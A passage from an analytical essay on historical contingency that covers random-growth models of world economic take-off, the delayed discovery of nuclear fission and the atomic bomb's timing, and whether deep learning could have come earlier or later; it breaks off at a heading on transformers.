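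Mokyr and Voth note that two identical economies can end up on very different paths, depending on their early luck. Under the conditions Acemoglu and Zilibotti simulated, however, every economy eventually succeeds, and luck affects only how long it takes. They simulated 100 economies for each of three assumptions about how quickly extra capital loses its value, starting from the poverty that repeated bad luck produces. The waits are in model periods, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

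| Fall in the return on extra capital | Average wait | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 19.5 | 11.6 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 44.9 | 23.7 | 0.53 |
| Slow | 116.2 | 63.0 | 0.54 |

People in the model live for two periods, so one period is perhaps 30 years. Under the fastest assumption about capital, the average wait is about 580 years, with a standard deviation of about 350. The tenth-luckiest economy takes 210 years and the tenth-unluckiest takes 900. The average wait depends heavily on the assumption about capital, but the standard deviation stays between 0.5 and 0.6 times the average.

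Mokyr and Voth doubt that this obstacle held back early industry. One owner could have financed even the largest textile mill without taking a huge risk, and many mill owners also had interests in canals, banks or insurance companies. Canals and harbours were expensive, but local investors usually raised the money. If Mokyr and Voth are right, the waits of several centuries are weak evidence about eighteenth-century Britain.

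## Random-growth models of the whole world economy

Voigtländer and Voth simulated one country at a time from 1700. A few researchers have instead modelled the output of the whole world over ten thousand years or more. They can choose almost any starting point and ask how much the date of a take-off would vary, without having to explain which country industrialized first.

### Growth that speeds up with size

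In ordinary exponential growth, an economy grows by the same percentage every year, however large it gets. The world economy hasn't grown like that. Its output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took millennia. The simplest equation for growth that speeds up with size is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the economy and s and B are constants. The yearly growth rate is s · y^B. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, as in Kremer's model of isolated regions.

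Whenever B is positive, y reaches infinity in a finite time. If the economy is growing at a rate g today, the time left is

time left = 1 ÷ (B × g)

Suppose that B is 0.5 and the economy grows by 1% a year at first. The time left is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01), or 200 years. The first doubling takes 59 years, and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before it, so the next three take 41, 29 and 21 years. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

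David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces this equation to Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted it to 2,000 years of world population data. They reasoned that people copy one another's innovations, so a larger population can grow faster. Their fitted equation implied that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. It began to fail within a decade, as the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half.

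### Twelve thousand years with random shocks

Roodman, who wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, added chance to the equation. In his version, output Y changes over a short time dt by

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) · dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) · dW

The s term is the growth that speeds up with size. The δ term is a steady gain or loss, such as the loss of useful knowledge. In the last term, dW is a random shock, independent of all earlier ones, and σ sets how large the shocks are.

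He fitted this to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. The best fit has a B of about 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by a little under half each time output doubles.

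At the start, the fitted growth rate is only 0.02% a year, while a typical yearly shock is about 0.5%. Over a century, shocks typically shift output by about 5%, while growth adds only 2%. Over a millennium, the shocks partly cancel, so they shift output by about 16%, while growth adds about 20%. Early shocks still have lasting effects because a larger economy grows faster.

Roodman's essay for general readers, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows 20 reruns from 10,000 BCE. One takes off, meaning that output becomes infinite, by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE. No real economy can produce infinite output, and he treats the infinity as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point. In one simulation in which growth uses up natural resources, output soars and then collapses to zero.

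The median take-off date for reruns from 10,000 BCE is 1527. A formula in the paper gives the date by which any given share of reruns has taken off. With the best-fit values, nine in ten take off between about 1900 BCE and 7400 CE. The rerun that took off by 3000 BCE was rare, since fewer than 1 in 100 do so that early, and about 1 in 7 still haven't taken off by 5000 CE. If the reruns start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, and nine in ten take off between about 2039 and 2059 with the best-fit values. The estimate of that median is uncertain by 16 years either way.

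From 10,000 BCE, the average wait is about 12,000 years with a standard deviation of about 2,900, a relative spread of about 0.25. From 2019, the average wait is about 28 years with a standard deviation of about 6, a relative spread of 0.21. In the imagined chain of 100 steps, the relative spread rose as fewer steps remained. Here each doubling takes about a third of the time left and its uncertainty shrinks in proportion, so the relative spread hardly changes and a rerun from 2019 is much like one from 10,000 BCE, only about 400 times faster.

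These figures don't account for uncertainty in the fitted values. The standard error of the 1527 median is about 3,300 years, larger than the standard deviation between reruns.

The essay and the paper give the same median dates but differ on some other points. The essay puts the chance that a rerun from 10,000 BCE never takes off at 1 in 100 million, whereas the paper puts it at about 1 in 6 billion. The standard error of the paper's figure is about 1 in 100 million, so the essay may have quoted that by mistake. The paper also plots 99 reruns, compared with 20 in the essay.

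### Long spells of fast and slow growth

If the shocks were independent, long spells of unusually fast or slow growth would be rare. Roodman tested this by predicting output at 14 dates from earlier data alone. For 1820, he fitted the model to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included the earlier surge. Recent output was low relative to the simulations, since 1990 according to the essay and since 1960 according to the paper.

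If the shocks were independent, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the chance of three in a row above the 90th anywhere among 14 dates would be about 1%. A formal test in the paper, using the fit to all the data, also finds a pattern that independent shocks would produce less than 1% of the time.

The same problem shows up over a longer period. The next table uses the best-fit values to calculate take-off dates from actual output in different years.

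| Starting point | World output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Median take-off | Nine reruns in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 1527 | 1900 BCE–7400 CE |
| 1 CE | 78 | 1220 | 880–1760 |
| 1000 CE | 120 | 1960 | 1700–2390 |
| 1820 | 741 | 2170 | 2070–2320 |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 2047 | 2039–2059 |

Only about 1 in 70 reruns of the model from 1 CE would have reached 2019 without taking off. Actual output rose by only half over the next thousand years, which made the median takeoff date more than seven centuries later. After 1820, growth was faster than the equation implies, and the median date became more than a century earlier. Because the slow and fast periods largely cancelled out, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the reruns from 10,000 BCE, which makes the model's fit look better than it is.

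Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts. At 2019's level of output, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate in the 2010s. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 2000, the median take-off year projected from then was 2031, and adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

The equation also makes shocks larger as the economy grows, a form he chose because it allows an exact solution. At 2019's level of output, a typical shock would change yearly growth by about 10 percentage points, but actual yearly growth stayed between −1% and 7.5% from 1950 to 2019. The model therefore has too much short-lived randomness in modern times and too little that lasts for generations.

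Lasting shocks would widen the spread from an early starting point, as common shocks do in a chain of inventions. With the same 30% variation as in that example, the relative spread from 10,000 BCE would rise from 0.25 to about 0.39, and the standard deviation would rise from 2,900 years to about 4,700. The 30% is illustrative, but 2,900 years is probably too low even if the rest of the model is right.

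### Starting a million years ago

Roodman also tried a longer series that starts in 1 million BCE, with a population of 125,000. He fitted the model to each series twice, once with yearly data after 1950 and once with data for every tenth year. Yearly figures include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which can make the estimate of B too small.

| Data used | B | Chance of no take-off from the start | Median from the start | Median from 2019 |
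|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 0.978 | never | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year | 0.63 | 0.611 | never | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 0.146 | 3620 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year | 0.55 | almost zero | 1527 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last fit. The medians from 2019 lie within about 30 years of one another, but the results from the ancient starting points range from near-certain take-off to near-certain failure. Even the two fits that start in 10,000 BCE have medians 2,000 years apart.

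In the first fit, an economy that produces less than about $77 million a year tends to shrink. World output in 1 million BCE was about $50 million, so in most reruns the economy dwindles away.

Roodman offers two explanations for why humanity succeeded anyway. One is observer selection. If only a few reruns lead to a civilization, anyone who studies economic history must live in one of them, so our success wouldn't be evidence that success was likely. The other is that the model is badly incomplete. It uses the same constants before and after people had language, and it can't represent how population growth kept incomes near subsistence. Observer selection has less bearing on the date of industrialization, since people could have written economic history in a world that industrialized in 1000 or in 3000.

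A threshold can make the outcome very sensitive to the starting point even without random shocks. In another of his simulations, population, technology, capital and skills all contribute to one another's growth. When technology, capital and skills each start at 0.03117 units, the economy takes off around 1800. When they start at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, it decays and never takes off. He chose these values to lie on either side of the threshold, so the simulation is not evidence that the real economy was ever that close to a threshold.

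### One growth mode after another

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different model in 2000, which Roodman summarizes. Hanson treated world output over the past 2 million years as a sum of exponentials:

y = c₁·e^(g₁t) + c₂·e^(g₂t) + c₃·e^(g₃t)

The terms represent growth modes that correspond roughly to toolmaking foragers, farming and industry. All are present from the start, but the faster ones begin so small that they have no visible effect for a very long time.

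Suppose that farming output grows by 0.1% a year and industrial output by 2%, and that industry starts at a millionth the size of farming. Industry catches up after about 730 years. Two centuries before that, industry is only 2% of the economy, and total output grows by 0.14% a year. When the two sectors are equal, total output grows by just over 1% a year. Total growth can therefore seem to speed up suddenly even when each sector grows at a constant rate.

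In this example, starting industry ten times smaller delays the crossover by only about 120 years, but halving its growth rate to 1% delays it by about 800 years. The date depends much more on the new mode's growth rate than on its initial size. As Roodman describes it, Hanson's equation has no random shocks, so it gives no spread of dates. Hanson also extrapolated from the few past modes to a next one, in which output would double in a matter of days.

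### New goods from old ones

Neither model includes individual inventions. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people make new goods by modifying or combining existing ones. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman is one of the four authors. If M is the number of kinds of goods, the number added in each period is

P · [α₁·M + α₂·C(M,2) + α₃·C(M,3) + α₄·C(M,4)]

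where C(M,2) is the number of possible pairs, C(M,3) the number of possible groups of three, and so on. P and the α's are fixed and together give the chance that a modification or combination produces a worthwhile new good. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four. A hundred goods can form 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million groups of four. The number of goods therefore grows slowly for a very long time and then explodes.

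Koppl and colleagues conclude that an industrial revolution was certain to happen eventually, even without special institutions, culture or genes. They consider it "largely accidental" that it happened in England in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

Institutions can still greatly change the date of industrialization by affecting P, even if they never change the final outcome. Koppl and colleagues accept that inventors produce less when powerful people seize what they make, and they treat this as a lower P. In their equation, halving P roughly doubles the wait. If the process has run for 200,000 years, as they suggest, a world with half the P throughout would have industrialized about 200,000 years later.

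Although P is a probability, the equation has no random shocks, so every rerun gives the same date. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) develops a version in which the number of goods changes at random. It also mentions another explanation for the same curve, in which the rate of innovation was low and constant until something raised it within a century or two. We can't tell from the curve's shape alone which explanation is right.

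In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) makes a stronger criticism, mainly of a longer 2023 version of the theory. He argues that its constants were chosen to reproduce the curve, so the good fit is weak evidence for the theory. For example, combinations are limited to four goods, though even a pencil needs wood, paint, graphite, brass and an eraser. He suspects that the long stagnation would disappear without this limit.

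With the constants printed in the 2018 paper and 50 goods in 1 CE, the model adds about 0.28 goods in the first period, and the number of goods explodes after about 60 periods. If a period is a year, the take-off comes in the first century, so either each period lasts for decades or the published curves used other values.

Diamond also objects to treating the variety of goods as a measure of knowledge. The assembly line was new knowledge, but Henry Ford used it to make huge numbers of identical cars. And if institutions were bad enough to reduce P to zero, the take-off would never come. Koppl and colleagues need only assume that P is above zero. That is probably true for the world as a whole, since P would reach zero only if every society stopped inventing for good. Diamond is right that the theory can't explain why England was first, though if Crafts is right, much of the answer may be luck.

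### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

How contingent the timing was depends heavily on whether growth sped up smoothly or in separate jumps. In Roodman's model, the relative spread stays near a quarter from any starting point. If a take-off instead depends on one particular event that has the same chance of happening each year, the relative spread is 1, and the pace of earlier growth is of little use in predicting when the event will happen.

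Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth accelerated smoothly. He thinks the data are too poor to tell whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. The weaknesses of Roodman's series support this view. For most dates before 1500, the series fills in income per person by assuming that income rose with population, and the population figures for 1 CE have an uncertainty range of 75% either way. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the population figures, admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

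Roodman checked how much such errors matter by raising or lowering all the figures, changing the oldest most. The median take-off date, projected from 2019, varied only between 2043 and 2050. But this test moves the ancient figures up or down together, so it can't show whether growth between them was smooth or came in bursts.

Garfinkel also finds it implausible that one equation with a few constants could describe ten thousand years of such varied history. Of the several alternatives he considers, including Hanson's modes, he thinks the most likely is that growth in each era followed no simple pattern but stayed below some rough ceiling. He cites radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Roodman's results partly support this objection. When he fitted his model to income per person instead of total output, the typical rerun took off before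 6600 BCE.

In the comments on the essay, Roodman replied that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 leads to infinity in a finite time. He also argued that nobody can say which curve fits better without specifying how the errors behave, because almost any curve can fit if the errors may take any form. Another commenter suggested that jumps in the world total can come from steady growth in one region that shows up only once the region is a large part of the world, much as in the example of farming and industry.

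Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* judges the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Roodman concedes that growth may have come in episodes, given how far his model underestimated output in 1820, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. But he points out that episodic growth doesn't rule out another explosion. If each new episode arrives sooner and brings faster growth than the last, as Hanson's extrapolation suggests, output would also head towards infinity in a finite time.

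## Nuclear fission and the date of the atomic bomb

Models of world output average out the effects of individual discoveries, but nuclear weapons and nuclear power both depended on a single one, the discovery of fission. The physicists and chemists involved left notebooks, letters and memoirs, so historians know unusually well who nearly discovered it and when.

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into two smaller ones. A neutron, one of the two kinds of particle in a nucleus, can trigger it. The split releases a lot of energy and usually a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. If each split causes two more, there are about a thousand splits after ten steps and a million after twenty, as the physicist Edward Teller explains on Web of Stories.

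### Nearly five years of misread results

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at one element after another. Many nuclei absorbed a neutron and turned into the next heavier element, so Fermi hoped to make element 93 from uranium, number 92, the heaviest element then known. Pearson (2015) reports in *On the belated discovery of fission* that Fermi expected one or two new rates of radioactive decay but found more than four. His group showed that one of the products was not uranium or any element slightly lighter, and concluded that it must be heavier. They ignored much lighter elements because physicists believed that a neutron could knock only small fragments out of a nucleus.

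The chemistry also misled Fermi's group. Segrè, who was a member, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that they expected element 93 to resemble the metal rhenium, and they found a substance that did. It was technetium, a much lighter element that nobody had yet identified, produced when uranium nuclei split.

The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out the gap in Fermi's argument the same year. She suggested that "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments", as *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) translates it. Researchers in Rome, Berlin and Paris knew of her article, according to Segrè, but none of them tested the idea. Noddack didn't either, though Segrè thinks a test would have been easy for her.

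Scientists missed at least four more chances to discover fission. Fermi's group put uranium in a detector that should have registered the fission fragments, but they had wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil, which stopped the fragments. Physicists in Zurich reportedly saw the signals and blamed faulty equipment. In 1936 the Berlin chemist Fritz Strassmann thought he had found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, but his colleague Lise Meitner told him to throw the result away. In Paris in 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a product that behaved like lanthanum, barium's neighbour in the periodic table, but did not conclude that the nucleus had split.

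In December 1938 Strassmann and Otto Hahn showed beyond doubt that one of the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons was barium. Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, had fled Germany that summer. Over Christmas in Sweden, she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus could wobble and divide like a drop of liquid. Frisch detected the fragments in January. He took the word "fission" from cell division, at a biologist's suggestion (*Nuclear fission*, 2026).

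A rough calculation can show whether this delay was unusually long. Suppose that each of the five missed opportunities, counting Noddack's article, had a one in three chance of leading to the discovery. All five would then fail 13% of the time. With a one in six chance each, they would all fail 40% of the time. But the opportunities weren't independent, because the same mistaken belief made researchers dismiss each clue. This made a long delay more likely than these percentages. If history were rerun from early 1934, the discovery could easily have come in 1935, or a little later than it did.

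Once the Paris and Berlin groups were close to the answer, no single team had much effect on when fission was discovered. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in a comment under *A bomb without Einstein?*, quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence as saying that if the Germans had kept fission secret, Americans would have found it "within a few weeks". Lawrence was thinking of Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who was already studying the products of uranium. Many laboratories confirmed Frisch's result almost at once.

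The idea of a neutron chain reaction spread just as quickly. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) finds that only two people, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, had thought of it in the six years before 1939. After the news of fission, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week.

### If Fermi's group had recognized fission

Segrè and his colleague Edoardo Amaldi both thought that someone could have discovered fission in 1935. Pearson agrees that Frisch's experiment would have been no harder then. Physicists could also have calculated that splitting uranium would release a great deal of energy, since Werner Heisenberg had worked out the essentials by 1933. But they lacked an explanation for such a split. The theory they trusted implied that an even split was almost infinitely less likely than the loss of a small fragment,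 and Niels Bohr's model of nuclear reactions, which Meitner and Frisch built on, did not appear until 1936. Clear measurements would probably have convinced people anyway, but some might have held out for a year or two.

Szilard would have been the person most eager to follow up Noddack's suggestion. He had already patented the chain reaction and planned to test every element for one, but he could not find money for the work. Pearson thinks Szilard would certainly have pursued the suggestion if he had seen it.

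Building a bomb required much more than discovering fission. In 1934 nobody had identified uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, or made plutonium, the artificial element also used in bombs. Researchers first made plutonium with cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, and even in 1939 only 14 cyclotrons were running worldwide. Above all, no government had a reason to pay for the factories a bomb required.

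The United States took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb. If fission had been discovered four years earlier, in early 1935, the same interval would have ended in mid-1941, but only if a government had begun spending on a wartime scale in 1938. More plausibly, laboratories would have finished most of the basic research by the outbreak of war in September 1939. A country that then committed itself fully, and worked as fast as the Americans did after 1942, would have had a bomb in about late 1942. If the United States had waited to commit until it entered the war in December 1941, it would have had one in about late 1944. The earlier discovery would therefore have brought the bomb forward by between several months and three years.

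Even a shift that small could have changed the war. Pearson suggests that the war might have gone nuclear sooner, that fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented it and let the Nazi regime survive, or that each side might have attacked early to destroy the other's nuclear plants. In Times Higher Education's *Fission* (1996), the physicist Joseph Rotblat asks whether Germany would have got the bomb first or scientists everywhere would have agreed not to work on weapons. He calls such questions idle speculation, but repeats Szilard's joke about deserving the Nobel peace prize for not pursuing his own idea. In 1935 Fermi was still in Fascist Italy and Meitner in Berlin, so the United States would have started with fewer of the refugees who later helped it.

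Germany might still have failed to use its head start. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany could have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944 only if it had begun an all-out project around mid-1940, and that even then it would probably have failed. In their view, the main obstacle was that no German physicist worked out how a bomb would function, and no official asked for such a study. They disagree with the historian Mark Walker, who thinks the scientists did as much as they could with the resources they had. An earlier discovery of fission would have given the scientists more time, but would not necessarily have interested the government.

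### What the American effort bought

Ord divides the American programme into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor support and three years of major commitment. The government had spent $1.83 billion by August 1945, only about $15 million of it before September 1942. At its peak in 1944, the project used 0.4% of national income and employed about 125,000 people. The total cost was high for a scientific project but equalled only nine days of American military spending.

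The Americans spent much of the money on getting the bomb sooner. They developed several ways of producing bomb material in parallel because they didn't know which would work in time. They pursued both uranium and plutonium bombs, and dropped one of each on Japan, three days apart.

Other countries had some of the same knowledge but committed later or on a smaller scale. The table combines Ord's dates for the first bombs with the commonly given dates for each government's decisions.

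| Country | Commitment | First bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | full effort from 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | small project from 1943, full effort from August 1945 | 1949 |
| Britain | national bomb project from 1947 | 1952 |
| France | atomic energy agency from 1945, bomb project from the mid-1950s | 1960 |
| Germany | small research project from 1939 | none |

The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb after fully committing to it, one more than the United States, though it had suffered far more from the war. But the Soviets knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and spies had given them thousands of pages of details. Ord reports that historians often credit the spying with saving one to two years. By that estimate, the Soviet programme would have taken five or six years without it, about as long as Britain's. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on its nuclear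 research, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

The American commitment depended on a few people. In 1941 Britain's MAUD committee reported to Washington that a bomb was practical, but the head of the American uranium committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade more powerful officials to act. Wellerstein thinks that without this British push, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. He doubts that Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt made much difference.

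The project might also have finished a year earlier, though this is far from certain. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* repeats Teller's claim that a poor choice of method for processing uranium in 1942 delayed the end of the war by about a year. Ord agrees that the Americans gave up too early on a cheaper method, which small teams made to work after the war. Popp and colleagues are less optimistic about that method, because it became economical only after many years of research on materials.

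### Without a world war

Without the world war, scientists would still have discovered fission by early 1939 and probably built a reactor during the 1940s. A bomb would have needed a government willing to spend heavily on something that might not work. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that even during the war, American leaders would have rejected such an expensive project if they hadn't expected it to help defeat Germany.

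If the United States had kept spending about $5 million a year, as it did in the first three years, it would have needed more than 350 years to spend what the bomb cost. A slower peacetime programme could have been much cheaper. The main plutonium plant and the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, together cost about $464 million by the end of 1945. A government that pursued only plutonium bombs and spent $50 million a year would have needed about nine years. If it had started in the mid-1940s, after the first reactor, it would have had a bomb in the mid-1950s.

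France's record suggests a similar date. France tested a bomb 15 years after founding its atomic energy agency, and 15 years after 1939 is 1954. Recovering from a war with little outside help slowed the French down. But they knew that a bomb would work and had rivals who already possessed one, and a peaceful world in 1939 would have had neither incentive.

These comparisons give the rough ranges below for three different histories.

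| Change to history | First atomic bomb |
|---|---|
| Physicists recognize fission in 1935, and war comes as before | 1942–1945 |
| The United States commits fully one or two years later | 1946–1947 |
| No world war | 1950–1965 |

The last range is the least certain. An arms race between the Soviet Union and the West could have produced a bomb before 1950, and without that rivalry, governments might have stopped at reactors for decades. *Nuking Berlin (Again)* (The Counterfactual History Review, 2015) quotes another scenario, imagined by the historian Steven Shapin, in which Britain develops the bomb and drops it on Berlin in July 1947. On these estimates, political decisions could have shifted the bomb's date by much more than an earlier discovery of fission could have.

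### What physicists expected

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from it as "moonshine". The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) headed its report "A theory exploded", but Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* notes that Rutherford was speaking only of what the methods and knowledge of the time allowed. Other leading physicists agreed with him. Einstein compared the attempt to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

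Szilard, then a refugee in London, read about the speech and began looking for a way around the problem it described. Atomic Archive quotes his later recollection that the idea of a chain reaction came to him in October 1933. He was right that a chain reaction was possible, but he didn't know which element would work, so he could not have given a useful date for a bomb. The first reactor ran nine years after he had the idea.

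After the discovery of fission, physicists could at least identify what they needed to find out. Early in 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. By 22 April, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for one. But a chain reaction did not guarantee a practical bomb. Bohr pointed out that natural uranium contained too little uranium-235 (*The Beginning of the Nuclear Age*, 2020), and said making a bomb would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory".

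Estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need also changed. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of many tons. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of uranium-235 would be enough. Their figure was too low, but it made building a bomb during the war seem possible.

Experts still disagreed about the date. In early 1941 the American uranium committee thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. In July the MAUD committee estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about a year and a half too early. MAUD predicted the force of the explosion to within a factor of four, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times its estimate. The two committees disagreed mainly about how hard the engineering would be, and MAUD's forecast also depended on a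 government deciding to pay for the bomb.

By then, secrecy had made it hard for outsiders to follow these programmes' progress. Szilard had persuaded several American physicists to hold back their results, and the government later withheld such results systematically. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing in American journals, and correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

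## Whether deep learning could have come earlier or later

Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, became the leading approach to AI only after 2012, although its main algorithm was in print by 1970. Unlike the atomic bomb, which depended on the discovery of fission, deep learning did not depend on one late discovery.

A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights until most of its answers are right. Backpropagation starts from the error in an answer and works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Deep networks have many layers and often millions or billions of weights, so training them takes a lot of simple arithmetic.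 Graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed to draw video-game images, can do thousands of these calculations at once.

### Repeated derivations of backpropagation

Engineers studying control problems derived the core of backpropagation first. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Kelley in 1960 and Bryson in 1961, with a simpler derivation by Dreyfus in 1962. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient modern form in a 1970 master's thesis that did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed applying it to neural networks in 1974 and did so in 1981. David Parker rediscovered it in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after their own discovery, and Werbos's work got little credit until Parker found it. *My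 First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) dates the algorithm to 1970, give or take a decade.

Without Rumelhart's group, neural-network researchers would probably have had backpropagation within a year or two, since both Parker and Yann LeCun described versions in 1985. An earlier start might not have helped much, given how slow computers were. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalls in *Rise of the Robots* that the computers readily available to robotics researchers ran at about a million instructions per second throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

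Neural networks also went out of favour twice. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of single-layer networks discouraged research on all kinds of neural networks. Interest revived after 1986, but by the late 1990s many researchers preferred support vector machines, which had a firmer mathematical theory and did better on many tests. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton recalled that machine-learning researchers "really lost interest in backpropagation".

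A later experiment suggests that backpropagation, which researchers had given up on, mostly needed faster computers. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used ordinary backpropagation to train plain networks on 60,000 handwritten digits, slightly distorting the images on each pass. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the best of the more complicated methods. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card that ran backpropagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. It would have taken about six months on the ordinary processor, and more than ten years on one from the late 1990s, which was at least 20 times slower still.

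### The image-recognition results of 2011 and 2012

People usually date deep learning's turning point to the ImageNet contest of autumn 2012, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. AlexNet, a deep network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, got 15% of the test images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber had published nearly the same method about eight months earlier, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012). They also used backpropagation on graphics cards to train deep convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Their system misclassified 0.54% of traffic signs, about half the human error rate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it cut the best error rate from 18.5% to 11.2%.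 LeCun's group was close behind, and both groups had papers on traffic signs at the same 2011 conference, according to the references in *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019).

Someone would therefore probably have matched AlexNet within a year or so. But the earlier successes had not persuaded most computer-vision researchers to switch, which suggests that a large public contest mattered too. Fei-Fei Li's group published the ImageNet collection in 2009, after paying people online to label the photographs. Few others were attempting a photograph collection as ambitious, so a replacement might have taken several years. Large labelled datasets of other kinds did exist. Cireşan and colleagues, for example, trained on more than a million handwritten Chinese characters from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and estimated that this would have taken over a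 year without graphics cards.

### Hardware built for games

The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes the strongest case for contingency in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors were good at long sequences of varied instructions, but they moved data too slowly for the large multiplications that neural networks need. AI researchers also mostly used the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, which suited logical rules. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but these did not last because each new design was expensive and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

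Hooker calls the later use of gaming chips (GPUs) for deep learning a "hardware fluke". She gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

How much later deep learning would have arrived without the fluke depends on how quickly other computers improved. Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the computing power a euro could buy had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that pace, ordinary processors would have made up the games card's 40-fold advantage in five to eight years. But by 2010, individual processor cores were no longer improving that quickly. If computing power per euro had grown only tenfold per decade, catching up would have taken 16 years.

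Without a games market, other sources of fast hardware could have shortened the delay to deep learning. Google trained a large network on 16,000 cores, so a rich company could do it without games chips, though at great expense. Scientists, film studios and the military also wanted fast parallel arithmetic. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which a large company could have managed if it expected neural networks to pay. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence which hardware companies build, as well as adapt to it. A delay of 3 to 10 years therefore seems a reasonable estimate.

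By the same reasoning, about 2007 seems to be the earliest plausible date for an AlexNet-like result. If the special chips of around 1990 had found buyers and kept a 40-fold lead, researchers might have had the computing power of 2010 in the early 2000s, but they would still have lacked the huge collections of labelled photographs from the web. In reality, researchers first ran neural networks on GPUs in about 2005, and until 2007 they had to write the calculations as graphics operations.

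### The transformer and large language models

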